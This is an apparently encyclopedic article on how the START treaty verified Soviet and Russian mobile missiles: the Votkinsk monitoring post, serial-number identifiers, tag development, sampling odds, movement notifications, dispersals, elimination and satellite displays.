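Russia's monitors at Magna had to leave a month later, on the same day INF monitoring ended at Votkinsk. Votkinsk was still making mobile missiles, so START allowed the Americans to stay. They lived outside the plant for the next eight and a half years, during which Russia had no monitors outside any American missile plant.

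### Closing the post

START expired on 5 December 2009 with no successor ready. That October, American and Russian negotiators in Geneva had signed an agreement on how to close the Votkinsk post. Its text appears in a US diplomatic cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009). The monitors had to hand over a final report and leave Russia by the day the treaty expired. They could take their equipment home or leave it to the Russians in usable condition. Russian experts examined any equipment going home, and monitors could be present. Trucks carrying the equipment through Belarus had to leave that country by the same deadline.

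The Americans also had to return the buildings that Soviet workers had put up for them under the INF treaty. They had named the headquarters after Roosevelt and the three living and working blocks after Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln. By the time they left, the United States had kept monitors at Votkinsk for more than 21 years.

The monitors' right to stay ended with the treaty, so keeping them there would have required a new agreement. The two governments' stated reasons for not simply extending the old system applied to START inspections as a whole. The Congressional Research Service reports that both wanted a system that was cheaper, simpler and less disruptive to military operations. When the Obama administration presented the successor treaty, New START, in 2010, it argued that 15 years of experience with START had made simpler and cheaper procedures possible. Russia also had a clear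 interest in ending an arrangement that since 2001 had placed resident monitors only on its territory.

Senator Jon Kyl warned in November 2009 that the end of START would deprive the United States of a significant source of information about Russia's strategic forces. New START, which took effect in February 2011, relied on other measures and did not place resident monitors at Votkinsk.

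## Serial numbers on every mobile missile

START required a serial number, formally a "unique identifier", on every mobile missile. Monitors at the factory gate could count missiles as they left, and the serial number was meant to let an inspector who came across a missile at a base years later check whether it was already in the count.

### What the owner had to number

The US State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines the identifier as a "non-repeating alpha-numeric production number" that the owner applies "using its own technology". In practice, this was the factory serial number the owner already used. The inspecting side supplied no plate, paint or seal. Soviet negotiators said their serial number might be part of a longer number, in which case they would mask the other characters.

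The place for the number depended on the missile's age and on how it travelled.

| Missile | Where the owner put the number | What inspectors could read |
|---|---|---|
| In a canister, already built when the two sides signed the treaty | Canister | Canister number |
| In a canister, left the plant after signature | Canister and first stage | Canister number; first-stage number only if it was visible from outside or the missile came out of its canister for elimination |
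| Without a canister, such as the Peacekeeper | First stage | First-stage number |

For the newer missiles in canisters, the owner had to report the two numbers as a pair and could not change them later. Soviet negotiators resisted extending this rule to older missiles. They said they were not certain of the first-stage numbers inside existing canisters, and that opening every canister to check would be an unacceptable burden. The older missiles therefore had weaker identification, even though they had left the factory before any American monitor could count them.

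Inspectors could read the numbers during the initial baseline inspections, during later inspections of declared and newly declared facilities, after dispersal exercises, and when the owner converted or eliminated missiles. Monitors at the factory portal could also read them, and the host had to give the monitors each new missile's number before the missile left. An escort chose where inspectors read a number from, but the position had to allow an accurate reading. If part of the launcher hid the number, the owner had to put a copy where inspectors could see it. SS-24s in silos were an exception, because nobody could read their numbers without lifting the missiles out.

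### From counting missiles to checking them

Fetter and Garwin set out the theory behind such a system in 1989. They used the word "tag" for any mark or device that identifies a weapon as one that a treaty permits. In their example, an inspector finds 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. The country may have 120 missiles, or it may have 50 and be moving them around. Inspectors could find out by visiting every site at once, but this would take a great many people and reveal the position of the whole force to a possible attacker.

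If every permitted missile has a tag, a limit on missiles becomes a ban on untagged missiles. Inspectors can then check each missile individually. A single missile without a valid tag proves a violation, even if the inspectors do not know how many missiles the country has or where the others are.

A tag works only if the owner cannot copy it, move it to another missile, or trick a reading device into registering a tag that is not there. It must also not help an enemy find the missile, which counts against anything that broadcasts its position continuously. A serial number meets this last condition because nobody can home in on it, but it offers much less protection against copying and moving.

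Fetter and Garwin doubted that inspectors would often find an untagged missile, because the owner controls access to the site. A government hiding untagged missiles would do better to delay or refuse an inspection than to let inspectors in. The evidence of cheating would then be the refusal itself, or a convoy leaving the site shortly before the inspectors arrived. Fetter and Garwin also saw a risk that other countries would come to accept only a missing tag as proof of cheating.

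### The tags that START did not use

The United States spent six years and about $30 million trying to develop a tag that the Soviet Union could not forge. *US START TID Development Program* (Fuller 2006), an account by a former manager of the work at the Department of Energy, gives these figures. The designers assumed that the opponent would have unlimited money and that no inspectors would be watching the tag between visits.

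The best-known result was the reflective particle tag, from Sandia National Laboratories. A technician mixed flakes of a shiny mineral, micaceous hematite, into clear plastic and applied the mixture to the missile. Different flakes shone when the tag was lit from different angles. *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992) compares the images to photographs of a starry sky. At a later inspection, a computer compared new images with the originals. A forger would have had to position thousands of flakes at the right angles, and the plastic was meant to break into small pieces if anyone peeled it off.

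Tolk, who worked at Sandia, explains the choice of a random pattern. Anyone with the same technology can reproduce a designed pattern, as counterfeiters had done with credit card holograms. People can also copy surface features and flat patterns, however complicated. A three-dimensional pattern that forms by chance is the hardest to copy, because even its maker cannot produce it twice. The drawback is that inspectors have to carry reading equipment and place it within about a millimetre of its earlier position.

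Even so, according to Fuller, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory defeated the first version for the US Joint Staff in about 1988 or 1989. The Department of Energy then widened the search to seven laboratories, and usually had one develop a tag while another tried to break it. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994) reports how several designs did when a contractor tested or assessed them for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency.

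| Design | What made each tag unique | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective particle tag | Random positions and angles of mineral flakes | Ten prototype reading systems, usable in the field with minor changes |
| Ultrasonic tag | Echoes from irregularities inside the missile's casing | Unique patterns, but the system rejected genuine matches too often |
| STAR fibre-optic seal | Light leaking at random between glass fibres | Too few good readings to show that each seal was unique |
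| Nonlinear junction tag | The response of a group of diodes to microwaves | Response changed with temperature |

The United States demonstrated the reflective particle tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989, before any tag was ready for production. Testers first tried it in operation in November 1990 and tried an improved version in April 1992. The two governments had signed the treaty nine months before that second trial, and it relied on the owner's own serial numbers.

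According to Fuller, the US government group that chose tags accepted the reflective particle tag and the ultrasonic tag in 1991–92, and the Defense Department prepared both for use. Hill and colleagues describe the ultrasonic tag less favourably, reporting that its developers recommended shelving it after the tests. Either way, the decision came too late to affect the treaty.

Fuller did not know why the negotiators dropped high-security tags, but suggested that one or both governments may have found them too complicated or too intrusive, or that the US government may have given them up for political convenience. The first two reasons are consistent with other evidence. American laboratories had designed the tags mainly for first-stage motors, and Soviet motors were inside canisters that the Soviet side did not want to open. The CargoScan dispute at Votkinsk in March 1990 had also shown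 how long a host could delay the use of a foreign machine. Hosts' objections have continued to shape tag design. *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, by DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, revisits a Sandia idea from the early 1990s that keeps the tag separate from the weapon, because a host may refuse to have a foreign device attached to a warhead.

### How many missiles inspectors needed to check

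Identifiers allow inspectors to check a sample of missiles instead of the whole force. Suppose that they can reach N missiles, that m of these are not on the list of permitted missiles, and that they choose n at random. Their chance of finding at least one illegal missile is:

**P = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)**

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only legal missiles, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of detection.

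If a country has 300 missiles that inspectors can reach and 30 are illegal, a random check of 30 has a 96.4 percent chance of finding at least one illegal missile. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ, gives almost the same answer, 1 − 0.9³⁰ or 95.8 percent. It assumes inspectors could pick the same missile more than once.

| Illegal missiles among 300 | Chance of detection with 30 checks, exact | Approximation |
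|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 26.0% |
| 10 | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 95.8% |

The approximation works well when inspectors check a small share of the stock. If they checked all 300 missiles, they would be certain to find a single illegal one, but the approximation would give a chance of only 63 percent.

For a large stock, the chance of finding an illegal missile depends mainly on the number of checks and the proportion of missiles that are illegal. With 3,000 missiles, 300 of them illegal, 30 checks would still have a 95.8 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling is therefore an efficient way to detect large-scale cheating, but it is poorly suited to finding one or two extra missiles.

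The formula also assumes that inspectors pick individual missiles at random from the whole force. START inspectors chose a facility and read the numbers there, so their odds of finding illegal missiles also depended on how those missiles were spread among facilities. Suppose that the 300 missiles are at ten bases, 30 at each, and that inspectors visit one base and read all 30 serial numbers. They are certain to find illegal missiles if each base has three, but have only a 10 percent chance if the owner has put all 30 illegal missiles at one base. They could improve their odds by visiting more bases or by using satellite pictures to choose one.

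Fetter and Garwin also considered a different kind of sampling, in which inspectors search random parts of the countryside where mobile missiles operate. They assumed that the area held 100 untagged missiles, that each inspection covered one percent of it, and that inspectors had a 20 percent chance of spotting any missile in the part they searched. Four inspections a year would then have about an 80 percent chance of finding an untagged missile within two years. The number of legal missiles does not affect this result, because inspectors can tell from the tags which ones to ignore.

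These calculations cover only missiles that inspectors can reach. If the owner moves the 30 illegal missiles to an undeclared shed, m is zero at the declared bases, and the chance of detection is zero however many serial numbers inspectors read.

### Keeping illegal missiles apart

A country that wanted to cheat therefore had a strong reason to keep its illegal missiles away from the declared force. That meant doing without the shelters, cranes, spare parts and technicians at declared bases. Fetter and Garwin argued that if inspectors could check tags at enough kinds of facility, a cheat would need a complete second system, with its own production, assembly, storage, testing, training, repair and deployment.

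Such a system would be expensive and hard to keep secret. Untagged missiles would need constant special handling, so more people would know about the violation and might reveal it. A train crash could also expose hidden missiles. Flight tests would be especially risky because the other side's satellites and radars could observe them, but untested missiles would be less useful. Fetter and Garwin added that a hidden stock would have to be a sizeable fraction of the permitted stock to matter militarily, which would probably require large secret facilities.

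According to the Congressional Research Service, START's measures as a whole would not have stopped a determined Soviet effort to produce and hide some extra missiles, but they raised the risk of detection if the Soviet Union tried to mix those missiles with the deployed force.

However, the second system could be incomplete. If the hidden missiles were the same type as legal ones, crews could train openly on the legal missiles, and permitted flight tests would show whether the design worked. Fetter and Garwin suggested limiting the number of people trained to operate the weapon, which would have partly closed this loophole. A country that planned to use its hidden missiles within a year or two could also have managed with little maintenance.

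### Duplicate numbers

A country could give an illegal missile the same serial number as a legal one so that it wouldn't have to keep the two apart. Each missile would look legitimate on its own, so inspectors with only a list of valid numbers would have to find both to discover the fraud.

Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, calculated how much this weakens a simple painted number. They imagined 20,000 permitted tanks at 50 sites and 2,000 extra tanks whose numbers are duplicates, but never of a tank at the same site. Each week inspectors visit two sites at random and check a tenth of the tanks at each. Their chance of seeing the same number twice is about 1.4 percent per week, so they need about a year to have an even chance of detecting a duplicate. If the tanks had tags that nobody could copy, the 2,000 extra tanks would have no valid tag, and a visit to one site would have a 98 percent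 chance of exposing the violation.

START's serial numbers were more useful because each side also had to report where its missiles were and give notice when they moved between facilities. If inspectors at one base found a number that the records placed at another, they would know something was wrong without having to find a second missile with the same number. They could also read the numbers after a dispersal exercise to check that the returning missiles belonged to that base.

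A country could still have cheated by giving a hidden missile the same serial number as a legal one and secretly swapping the two. Inspectors would have found one missile with that number where they expected it, and the country could have serviced the hidden missile in the declared repair shop. But it would have had to make the swap without satellites noticing, and repeat it whenever a hidden missile needed repair.

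The cheat would also need an extra missile. Once monitors were at the factory gate, they could read each new missile's number as it left and would notice a repeat. The extra missile would therefore have had to come from a secret plant or from missiles built before monitoring began. Serial numbers alone could not rule out either source.

### Swapped canisters

Inspectors normally read the number on the canister, not the missile, so a cheat could also have changed the contents without moving the canister. Fetter and Thomas Garwin had warned in 1989 that an undeclared missile could travel to a declared facility in a canister that had a tag but no seal. They suggested allowing the owner to take missiles out of canisters only at monitored repair depots. A sensor or seal would show whether anyone had opened a canister elsewhere. Richard Garwin had suggested one version to them, a net woven from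 a single optical fibre around the canister. Technicians could reach small parts through the net, but nobody could remove the missile without cutting the fibre and interrupting the light in it.

START relied on the pairing of canister and first-stage numbers rather than on seals of this kind. If the owner put a different missile into canister 1047, the first stage would no longer match the record. Inspectors usually could not have seen the mismatch until the missile was eliminated, because the first stage was out of sight. The check could therefore deter a swap but was unlikely to reveal one quickly. It also did not apply to missiles built before the treaty, which had no recorded first-stage number, and it would fail if the owner copied the original first-stage number onto the replacement.

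Counting every canister as a missile reduced the benefit of swapping an undeclared missile into a declared canister. The swap did not lower the official count, and the missile that came out needed another canister before its owner could store, move or launch it in the usual way. To gain a usable extra weapon, a cheating country needed a spare missile and a spare canister, and had to hide one loaded canister from inspectors.

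### Numbers issued by the party being checked

The missile's owner made the serial numbers, applied them and supplied the list that inspectors checked them against. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics objected to this arrangement in New START, START's successor, which extended serial numbers to other missiles and to bombers. They argued that because Russia supplies the list, the United States cannot confirm that each number is unique. The objection also applies to START's older missiles, but it is weaker for those that left a plant while foreign monitors were at the gate.

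START compensated partly by requiring the owner to report the numbers before inspectors came. The owner could not change them afterwards, so it could not invent a valid number for an illegal missile when inspectors found one. Using the factory's normal production numbers may also have helped, because anyone who falsified them would have had to keep the factory's records consistent with the false numbers.

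The United States relied on its own labels in a less important case. Its Minuteman II and Minuteman III missiles had identical first stages, so it marked the motor casings with permanent decals reading "II" or "III". The US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) explains that Russian inspectors could use the decals to count each type. The United States put similar decals on its few remaining Minuteman I stages, but Russia still maintained that a Minuteman I was a Minuteman III. The disagreement had no practical effect because START did not limit spare missiles of either type. Labels applied by the owner are adequate when the owner would gain little by lying, but they need more independent support when one false label could hide a nuclear missile.

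*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) applies cryptography to records that the weapons' owner keeps. It describes a "Warhead Passport", a digital history of each warhead. Whenever the owner moves, inspects or dismantles a warhead, it adds an entry and sends the other side a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the contents of the entry without revealing them. Each commitment is linked to the one before, so the owner cannot rewrite the history without detection. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the change obeys the treaty's rules, for example that the warhead has not gone to a forbidden location, without disclosing where it is. The other side can also ask the owner to reveal selected past entries and compare them with what its inspectors or satellites saw at the time. Because each country may distrust the other's standards, the system combines American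 and Russian hash functions, the procedures that produce the codes, and remains secure as long as either one is unbroken. It still depends on each country's own inventory database. Perry argues that governments have good reason to keep those databases accurate, because errors could lead to lost or stolen warheads. However, a warhead that its owner never entered in the system would have no passport, and proofs about other warheads would not reveal it.

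## Reporting movements from the factory to destruction

START's serial numbers were more useful because there was also a record of the weapons' locations. To create this record, each side first declared its weapons in a database, then had to report changes for as long as the treaty lasted. The US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty* contains the rules for these reports.

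### The database and the message line

The database gave the numbers, types and locations of each side's missiles, launchers and bombers. The first version, with figures for September 1990, was part of the treaty. Each side had to update its figures within 30 days of the treaty taking effect. After that, it sent a full update every six months and reported individual changes within five days. The treaty took effect in December 1994, so the six-month periods ended in June and December.

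Each side sent serial numbers in a list separate from the database, also within the first 30 days. The list gave the location of every mobile missile, or its destination if it was travelling.

The database gave positions to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, so two similar sites close together could be hard to tell apart. In that case, the other side could ask for more precise information, and the owner had 15 days to reply. Under Article VIII of the treaty (State Department text), each side could publish the 1990 figures but needed the other's agreement to publish coordinates or site diagrams.

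The two countries sent the reports through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were in permanent contact with each other. The receiving centre had to acknowledge each message within an hour. Both sides used Greenwich Mean Time, and they numbered their messages so that a correction could refer to the original. According to *START I*, another part of the US government's commentary on the treaty, the reports were meant to help analysts understand activity that satellites detected and to help inspectors prepare.

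### From the plant to a depot

Suppose that an SS-25 with the serial number 2216 leaves the Votkinsk plant by rail on 1 March. Over its life, its owner would have to send these notices:

| Event | Deadline | Main contents | Serial number included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile leaves the plant | Within 5 days | Change in numbers, type, location, date | Yes |
| Missile arrives after a transit | Within 48 hours of arrival | Origin, destination, both dates, means of transport | Yes |
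| Missile joins the deployed force | Within 5 days | Change in numbers, type, location, date | Yes |
| Relocation is about to begin | At least 24 hours before | Number of launchers, origin, destination, date | No |
| Relocation ends | Within 48 hours of arrival | Origin, destination, both dates, positions on the way | Yes |
| Exercise dispersal begins | Within 18 hours of the start | Bases taking part, date and time | No |
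| Exercise dispersal ends | Within 8 hours of the end | Date and time, launchers that have not returned | No |
| Elimination is about to begin | At least 30 days before | Place, date, procedures | Yes |
| Elimination ends | Within 5 days | Change in numbers, type, location, date | Yes |

The missile enters the count when it passes through the gate, where its owner has already declared it to the monitors. The owner now has one more non-deployed missile and must report the change by 6 March unless another notice covers it.

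The missile is now in transit, the treaty's term for a non-deployed missile's journey from one facility to another. The treaty limited each transit to 30 days, so missile 2216 must arrive by 31 March. It reaches a storage depot on 12 March, and its owner has until 14 March to report the journey.

The time limit mattered because inspectors could not count a missile on a train. Without it, either side could have kept spare missiles permanently "in transit". Between journeys, non-deployed missiles had to be at a few kinds of declared facility, such as depots, repair plants, test ranges and the maintenance facilities of missile bases. Each side could have no more than 50 storage and repair facilities for all its long-range missiles, including those for silos and submarines.

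### An inspection at the depot

While missile 2216 is in storage, its owner has nothing new to report, but inspectors can check the existing reports. Suppose the records show 14 missiles at the depot. In June, a team of up to ten American inspectors lands at an agreed airport and names the depot as the site it wants to visit.

According to *START I*, starting one hour after the time set for naming the site to be inspected, nothing large enough to hold an item the inspectors were looking for could leave that site. The host had to get the team there within nine hours of the time set for naming it. The escort then had up to an hour for a briefing, which included the number and type of missiles present and a diagram of their locations. The inspectors had 24 hours to check this information, or 32 if the escort agreed to an extension.

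Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold an SS-25's first-stage motor. This size threshold was lower than the one at the factory gate, so inspectors at a depot could find missile parts that monitors at the gate would normally have let through.

The inspectors can now compare the earlier notices, the escort's statement and what they see. If they find 14 missiles with the right serial numbers, all three match. The owner sent the notices before it knew which site the inspectors would choose, so it could not adjust them to suit the visit.

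Suppose instead that the inspectors find a fifteenth missile, and the escort says it arrived yesterday. This could be true, because the owner has 48 hours to report a transit. But the notice due tomorrow must give the missile's origin, departure date and serial number. If the missile is illegal, the owner has to invent a journey that matches another facility's records and a serial number that doesn't belong to a missile somewhere else. The owner could explain the discrepancy this way for a day or two, but inspectors and analysts would then have new claims to check.

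Inspectors never checked most reports this way. Each side could make 15 such inspections a year, including any visits to suspect sites, with no more than two at the same facility. The inspections covered silo missiles, submarines and bombers as well as mobile missiles. They worked mainly as a deterrent, since the owner didn't know which facilities inspectors would visit and so had to keep accurate records at all of them.

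### On the launcher and between bases

In September a train takes missile 2216 to a base for road-mobile missiles, which requires another transit notice. The crew there loads it onto an additional launcher. The missile now counts as deployed, and the owner has five days to report the change.

The launcher could then make routine movements within the deployment area around its base without notice. The rules were stricter for the SS-24's trains, which had no such area. Their owner had to give 24 hours' notice before a train left for a routine movement and report its return within 24 hours. No more than half of the rail-mobile launchers could be on routine movements at once, and the notices helped the other side check this limit.

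For a road-mobile missile, the stricter reporting began when it moved to a new base. A deployed missile and its launcher had 25 days to complete this one-way move, which the treaty called a relocation. Suppose missile 2216 is to leave for another base on 10 May. Its owner must give at least 24 hours' notice. If the plan changes, the owner must correct the notice at least 12 hours before the scheduled date, or send a new one if the departure moves by more than four days.

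Once the missile has arrived, the owner has 48 hours to send its serial number and a record of the route. For any part of the journey outside a deployment area, this record must give the launcher's position at least once every four days. The record of a 20-day journey would contain about five positions, each with a date and time.

The other side received these positions only after the journey, when they were of little use for attacking the launcher, but analysts could compare them with satellite pictures they already had. Falsifying the record was risky because the owner could not be sure which parts of the route the satellites had photographed. The advance notice was also useful because, without it, a launcher on an unexpected road might have looked like an undeclared one.

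A country could have no more than 15 percent of its deployed road-mobile launchers, or five if that was more, away from their bases for relocation at one time. A country with 200 such launchers could therefore relocate 30 at a time. This limit prevented countries from using relocation as an excuse to empty their bases.

### Exercise dispersals

Armies also need to practise sending a base's whole force into the countryside, which START called an exercise dispersal. The owner did not have to announce the exercise beforehand, but had to name the participating bases within 18 hours of its start. Until the exercise ended, the other side could not choose those bases for ordinary inspections or ask for their launchers to be displayed to satellites.

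An exercise was therefore an opportunity to move missiles without inspection, and Article XIII of the treaty limited it in several ways:

- A country could hold no more than two exercise dispersals in any period of two calendar years.
- Each could last no more than 30 days.
- The owner could not hold one during the initial baseline inspections, or at a new base before the other side had had a chance to inspect it.
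- If inspectors had already chosen a base for an ordinary inspection, its missiles could not leave on an exercise until the inspection was over.

Under these rules, exercises could keep inspectors away from a base for at most 60 days in two years. The last rule prevented the owner from using an exercise to empty a base that inspectors had just named.

Within eight hours after an exercise ended, the owner had to report how many launchers were still away from each part of each base. If a road-mobile launcher had not returned, the owner had to give its location and the reason, unless the owner was willing to take inspectors to it.

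The other side could then inspect up to 40 percent of the bases that had taken part, choosing them at random, with at least one for each type of missile. Inspectors checked that the launchers at the base and those still away did not add up to more than the declared number. Suppose missile 2216's base has 27 declared launchers and the owner reports that two have broken down on the road. Inspectors should find 25 at the base. If they find 26, the total is 28, one more than declared. Inspectors could also check the serial numbers of the missiles that had come back.

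If ten bases of the same type had taken part, inspectors could visit four. If one base had an extra launcher, they would have a 40 percent chance of choosing that base. If two bases did, they would have a 67 percent chance of choosing at least one of them. These odds apply only to extra launchers that returned to the bases, since inspectors would not find one that stayed hidden in a forest. The inspection could show that the owner had not used the exercise to bring hidden missiles into the declared force.

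### Operational dispersals

An operational dispersal was for real military needs, such as a crisis, and had far fewer restrictions. Article XIV did not limit how many dispersals a country could hold, how long they could last or how many launchers could take part. The country had to report the start of a dispersal within 18 hours and give its reasons. It could then suspend most notices, inspections, displays to satellites and the destruction of weapons.

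The treaty probably allowed so much freedom because mobile missiles depended on staying hidden, though the text does not state a reason. Reporting their positions or bringing them back for inspection during a crisis would have removed this protection when it mattered most. The Soviet military also could not know how long a crisis would last, so a 30-day limit might have forced it to bring the missiles back too early. The American military had similar interests, because the right also covered bombers and missile submarines.

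Some checks continued. A separate 1988 agreement still required the owner to announce missile flight tests, and the owner was not allowed to interfere with satellites or suspend monitoring at the factory gates. According to *START I*, suspending that monitoring would have reduced confidence that the owner was keeping to the limit on non-deployed mobile missiles. But flights bringing new monitors or cargo needed agreement through diplomatic channels.

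The main risk was breakout: a country with hidden missiles could have declared an operational dispersal, then brought them out and loaded them onto launchers while no inspectors were visiting its bases. Satellites might have detected unusual activity, but nearly the whole force would have been moving. Announcing a dispersal would have alarmed the other side, however, so this was a poor way to cheat quietly in peacetime.

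A second risk was that the records would be less complete afterwards. The owner decided when the dispersal ended. By then, its road-mobile launchers had to be back in their deployment areas or on a relocation. It then had three days to send either all the notices it had missed, or updated database figures with notices of any journeys still under way.

The second option gave the other side the new totals but not most of the movements behind them. It also did not require a new list of serial numbers, because the database did not include them. If missile 2216 had moved to another base during the dispersal, inspectors might have found it somewhere they did not expect. They could still have checked that its number belonged to a declared missile, but its recorded location would have been less useful for detecting a duplicate.

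Ordinary inspections could resume four days after the owner reported the end of the dispersal. The other side could also request two extra displays of mobile launchers or bombers within 30 days, but it did not get a special round of inspections like the one after an exercise. The follow-up was therefore weaker, even though this kind of dispersal was larger and less restricted than an exercise.

### Destroying the missile

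After years of service, missile 2216 comes off its launcher and travels by rail to an elimination facility. The owner had to list these facilities in the database and could not scrap a mobile missile at its base. At least 30 days before elimination began, the owner had to report the missile's serial number, the place, the planned date and the method. Inspectors could then attend, with at least 72 hours' notice before they arrived in the country.

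The procedures are in the US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996). Before the inspectors arrived, the owner had to take off the re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads. It could also remove and keep the guidance electronics, take the missile out of its canister and separate the stages. START did not require anyone to destroy the warheads.

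Inspectors first read the serial number and took measurements to confirm the type of missile. If they could not identify a missile that was still in its canister, the host had to help by letting them look through a maintenance hatch, cutting an opening or, if necessary, taking the missile out. Soviet negotiators had resisted making removal compulsory. According to *START I*, they said that the solid fuel could become dangerous outside the canister's controlled environment.

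The inspectors then watched the destruction:

- **Fuel:** The owner burned or blew up any stages that still contained fuel.
- **Missile body:** It crushed, flattened, cut in two or blew up the motor casings, nozzles and front section.
- **Canister:** It crushed, flattened or blew up the canister, or cut it into pieces.

The rules on cutting were meant to prevent repairs. The owner of a segmented canister, for example, had to cut each segment somewhere other than at a joint, so that nobody could bolt the canister back together. At the end, the team leader and an escort signed a report of what the inspectors had seen. The governments decided later whether the elimination complied with the treaty. Missile 2216 left the count once the work was complete, and its owner had five days to report the change.

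Launchers had a separate procedure, in which the owner of a road-mobile launcher cut up the mechanism that raised the missile and removed at least 78 centimetres from the back of the vehicle. It could then use the vehicle for other work, as the Soviet side had wanted, but was not allowed to lengthen it again. *START I* traces the ban on lengthening to the INF treaty, under which Soviet workers had shortened some SS-23 missile vehicles and later welded sections back on. The owner of a rail-mobile launcher had to cut the railcar in half.

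### Test launches and accidents

Flight-testing a missile also removed it from the count. The owner announced the planned date, the launch area and the area where the re-entry vehicles would land, along with technical details of the missile's radio signals. The other side could observe the flight with its own sensors, so it did not need inspectors at the launch site. The owner then had five days to report that it had one fewer missile.

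The test left behind an empty canister, which no longer counted as a missile. A cheat could have used it to store, transport and launch an undeclared missile. Article VII therefore required the owner to destroy canisters left at test ranges or bases, either in the open on site or at an elimination facility. If the owner first moved a canister between facilities, the owner had to report the move within 48 hours.

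Inspectors had no right to watch the destruction of these canisters, so verification depended on satellites and on procedures the two delegations had set out in letters. A separate agreed statement let owners refurbish canisters after launches. Once a refurbished canister left a plant with a new missile inside, it would count as a missile again.

Accidents were harder to verify. If a missile was damaged beyond repair, the owner had to destroy it under the usual procedures, including inspection. But if the owner judged that a missile had been lost in an accident, it only had to report the assumed date, the approximate place and any known circumstances within five days. The missile was no longer counted from that date, even if there was no wreckage to inspect. A government could have invented an accident and hidden the missile, but it would have needed a convincing story and could hardly have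 done this often.

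## Permitted bases and displays in the open

START also limited where a mobile launcher could be, which made reports of movements easier to check. Each side could ask the other to bring some of its launchers into the open to be counted by satellite.

### Restricted areas and deployment areas

Article VI of the treaty, in the State Department text, set up two nested zones for road-mobile launchers. The launchers were based in a restricted area, which could cover at most five square kilometres and hold at most ten deployed launchers, all for the same type of missile. They could leave it for training and exercises within a surrounding deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, slightly smaller than England. A deployment area could contain several restricted areas but only one missile base, so it was clear which base a launcher there belonged to.

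A launcher could leave its restricted area only for a routine movement, a relocation or a dispersal. A routine movement was a trip for training, maintenance or testing that ended where it began. Road-mobile launchers had to stay inside the deployment area on these trips, so the treaty did not limit how many could be out at once. Only half of the SS-24 trains could be out at a time because they could travel any distance, according to the US government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists archive. Article VI set no time limit on routine movements, and the United States later objected when Russia kept launchers outside their restricted areas for long periods.

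The deployment areas greatly reduced the territory where a launcher could be without explanation. Russia kept its road-mobile missiles in nine areas in mid-1997, according to armscontrol.ru. Nine areas of the maximum size would have covered 1.125 million square kilometres, or less than 7 percent of the country. Outside them, a road-mobile launcher had to be at another declared facility, on a journey that its owner had to report, or taking part in an operational dispersal. An unexplained sighting outside the areas would have been much stronger evidence of cheating than a sighting inside one.

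Article VI also limited shelters. If an owner declared nine launchers at a restricted area, the shelters there could hold only nine. A tenth would have had to stand outside, where a satellite might see it, or stay somewhere else.

Analysts knew what each restricted area should look like because the two sides exchanged scale diagrams and photographs, under rules reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex J. Other Requirements*. Each diagram showed a restricted area's boundary, its shelters and the roads between them. The photographs showed each type of launcher without covers, beside a gauge marked in half-metre sections. The database gave the number of launchers and shelters at each base. The Federation's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* notes that neither side had to accept the other's figures as correct, so either could question them later.

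Rail-mobile launchers had their own bases, called rail garrisons. Each side could have up to seven, each with no more than five parking sites and two rail entrances. A garrison could have only one shelter for each declared train. Parked trains of the same type had to have the same arrangement of railcars, which made them easier to recognise from above.

### How a display worked

Under Article XII, each side could request seven displays a year. Each request could cover only one of these: road-mobile launchers, rail-mobile launchers or the bombers at one air base. The United States had no mobile missiles in service, so Russia could request only bomber displays.

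A side requesting a display of road-mobile launchers had to name one missile base and the restricted areas there that the display would cover. No more than ten percent of the other side's deployed road-mobile launchers could be based in the areas named. Neither side could request a display at the same base more than twice a year.

The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after the request. If the United States sent a request at 20:00 on Monday, the host had until 08:00 on Tuesday to open the roofs of all the shelters in the chosen areas and place the launchers beside the shelters or halfway out of them. Everything had to stay in view, without camouflage, until 14:00. The United States knew when its satellites would pass over the base, so it could time the request so that they passed during the display.

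With the roofs open, a satellite could see into the shelters as well as count the launchers outside. The commentary notes that this in effect required the owner to build shelters with roofs that opened.

The host could cancel a display only for reasons beyond its control. Under the notification rules in the US State Department text, it had to explain the cancellation within 12 hours of the request and, if possible, say roughly when a new display could take place. The cancelled request did not count towards the seven. Cloud did not stop the host from moving its launchers, so the requesting side had probably wasted a request if cloud spoiled the pictures.

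For rail-mobile launchers, the host had to pull whole trains out of their shelters. One request could cover eight parking sites, but no more than two at any garrison. In 1997 Russia had three garrisons with 12 rail-mobile missiles each, according to armscontrol.ru. With three launchers on a train, that meant four trains per garrison. The host could therefore have to display six of the 12 trains in response to one request, or half the rail-mobile force, compared with a limit of ten percent for road-mobile launchers.

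### Why concealment was legal the rest of the time

The ban on concealment in Article IX exempted missile bases and deployment areas, where road-mobile missiles spent most of their time. The ban still applied elsewhere, including at test ranges, where it helped the other side see which missile went with which launcher. Article XII also suspended the exemption for at least six hours at the places chosen for a display.

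This compromise was possible because counting launchers and attacking them require different information. An analyst can count launchers by seeing them at one moment, wherever they go next, but an attacker has to know where they will be when the warheads arrive.

Suppose that a missile takes half an hour to reach its target, that its warhead can destroy any launcher within three kilometres, and that launchers drive at 40 kilometres an hour. A launcher that leaves its shelter when the missile is fired could be up to 20 kilometres away when the warhead lands. The attacker would need about 45 warheads to cover that circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the launcher could be anywhere in a maximum-size deployment area, the attacker would need about 4,400, close to the 4,900 missile warheads that START allowed each side. These figures are rough because a real attacker could ignore land that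 heavy trucks cannot cross, but would also need extra warheads to avoid leaving gaps.

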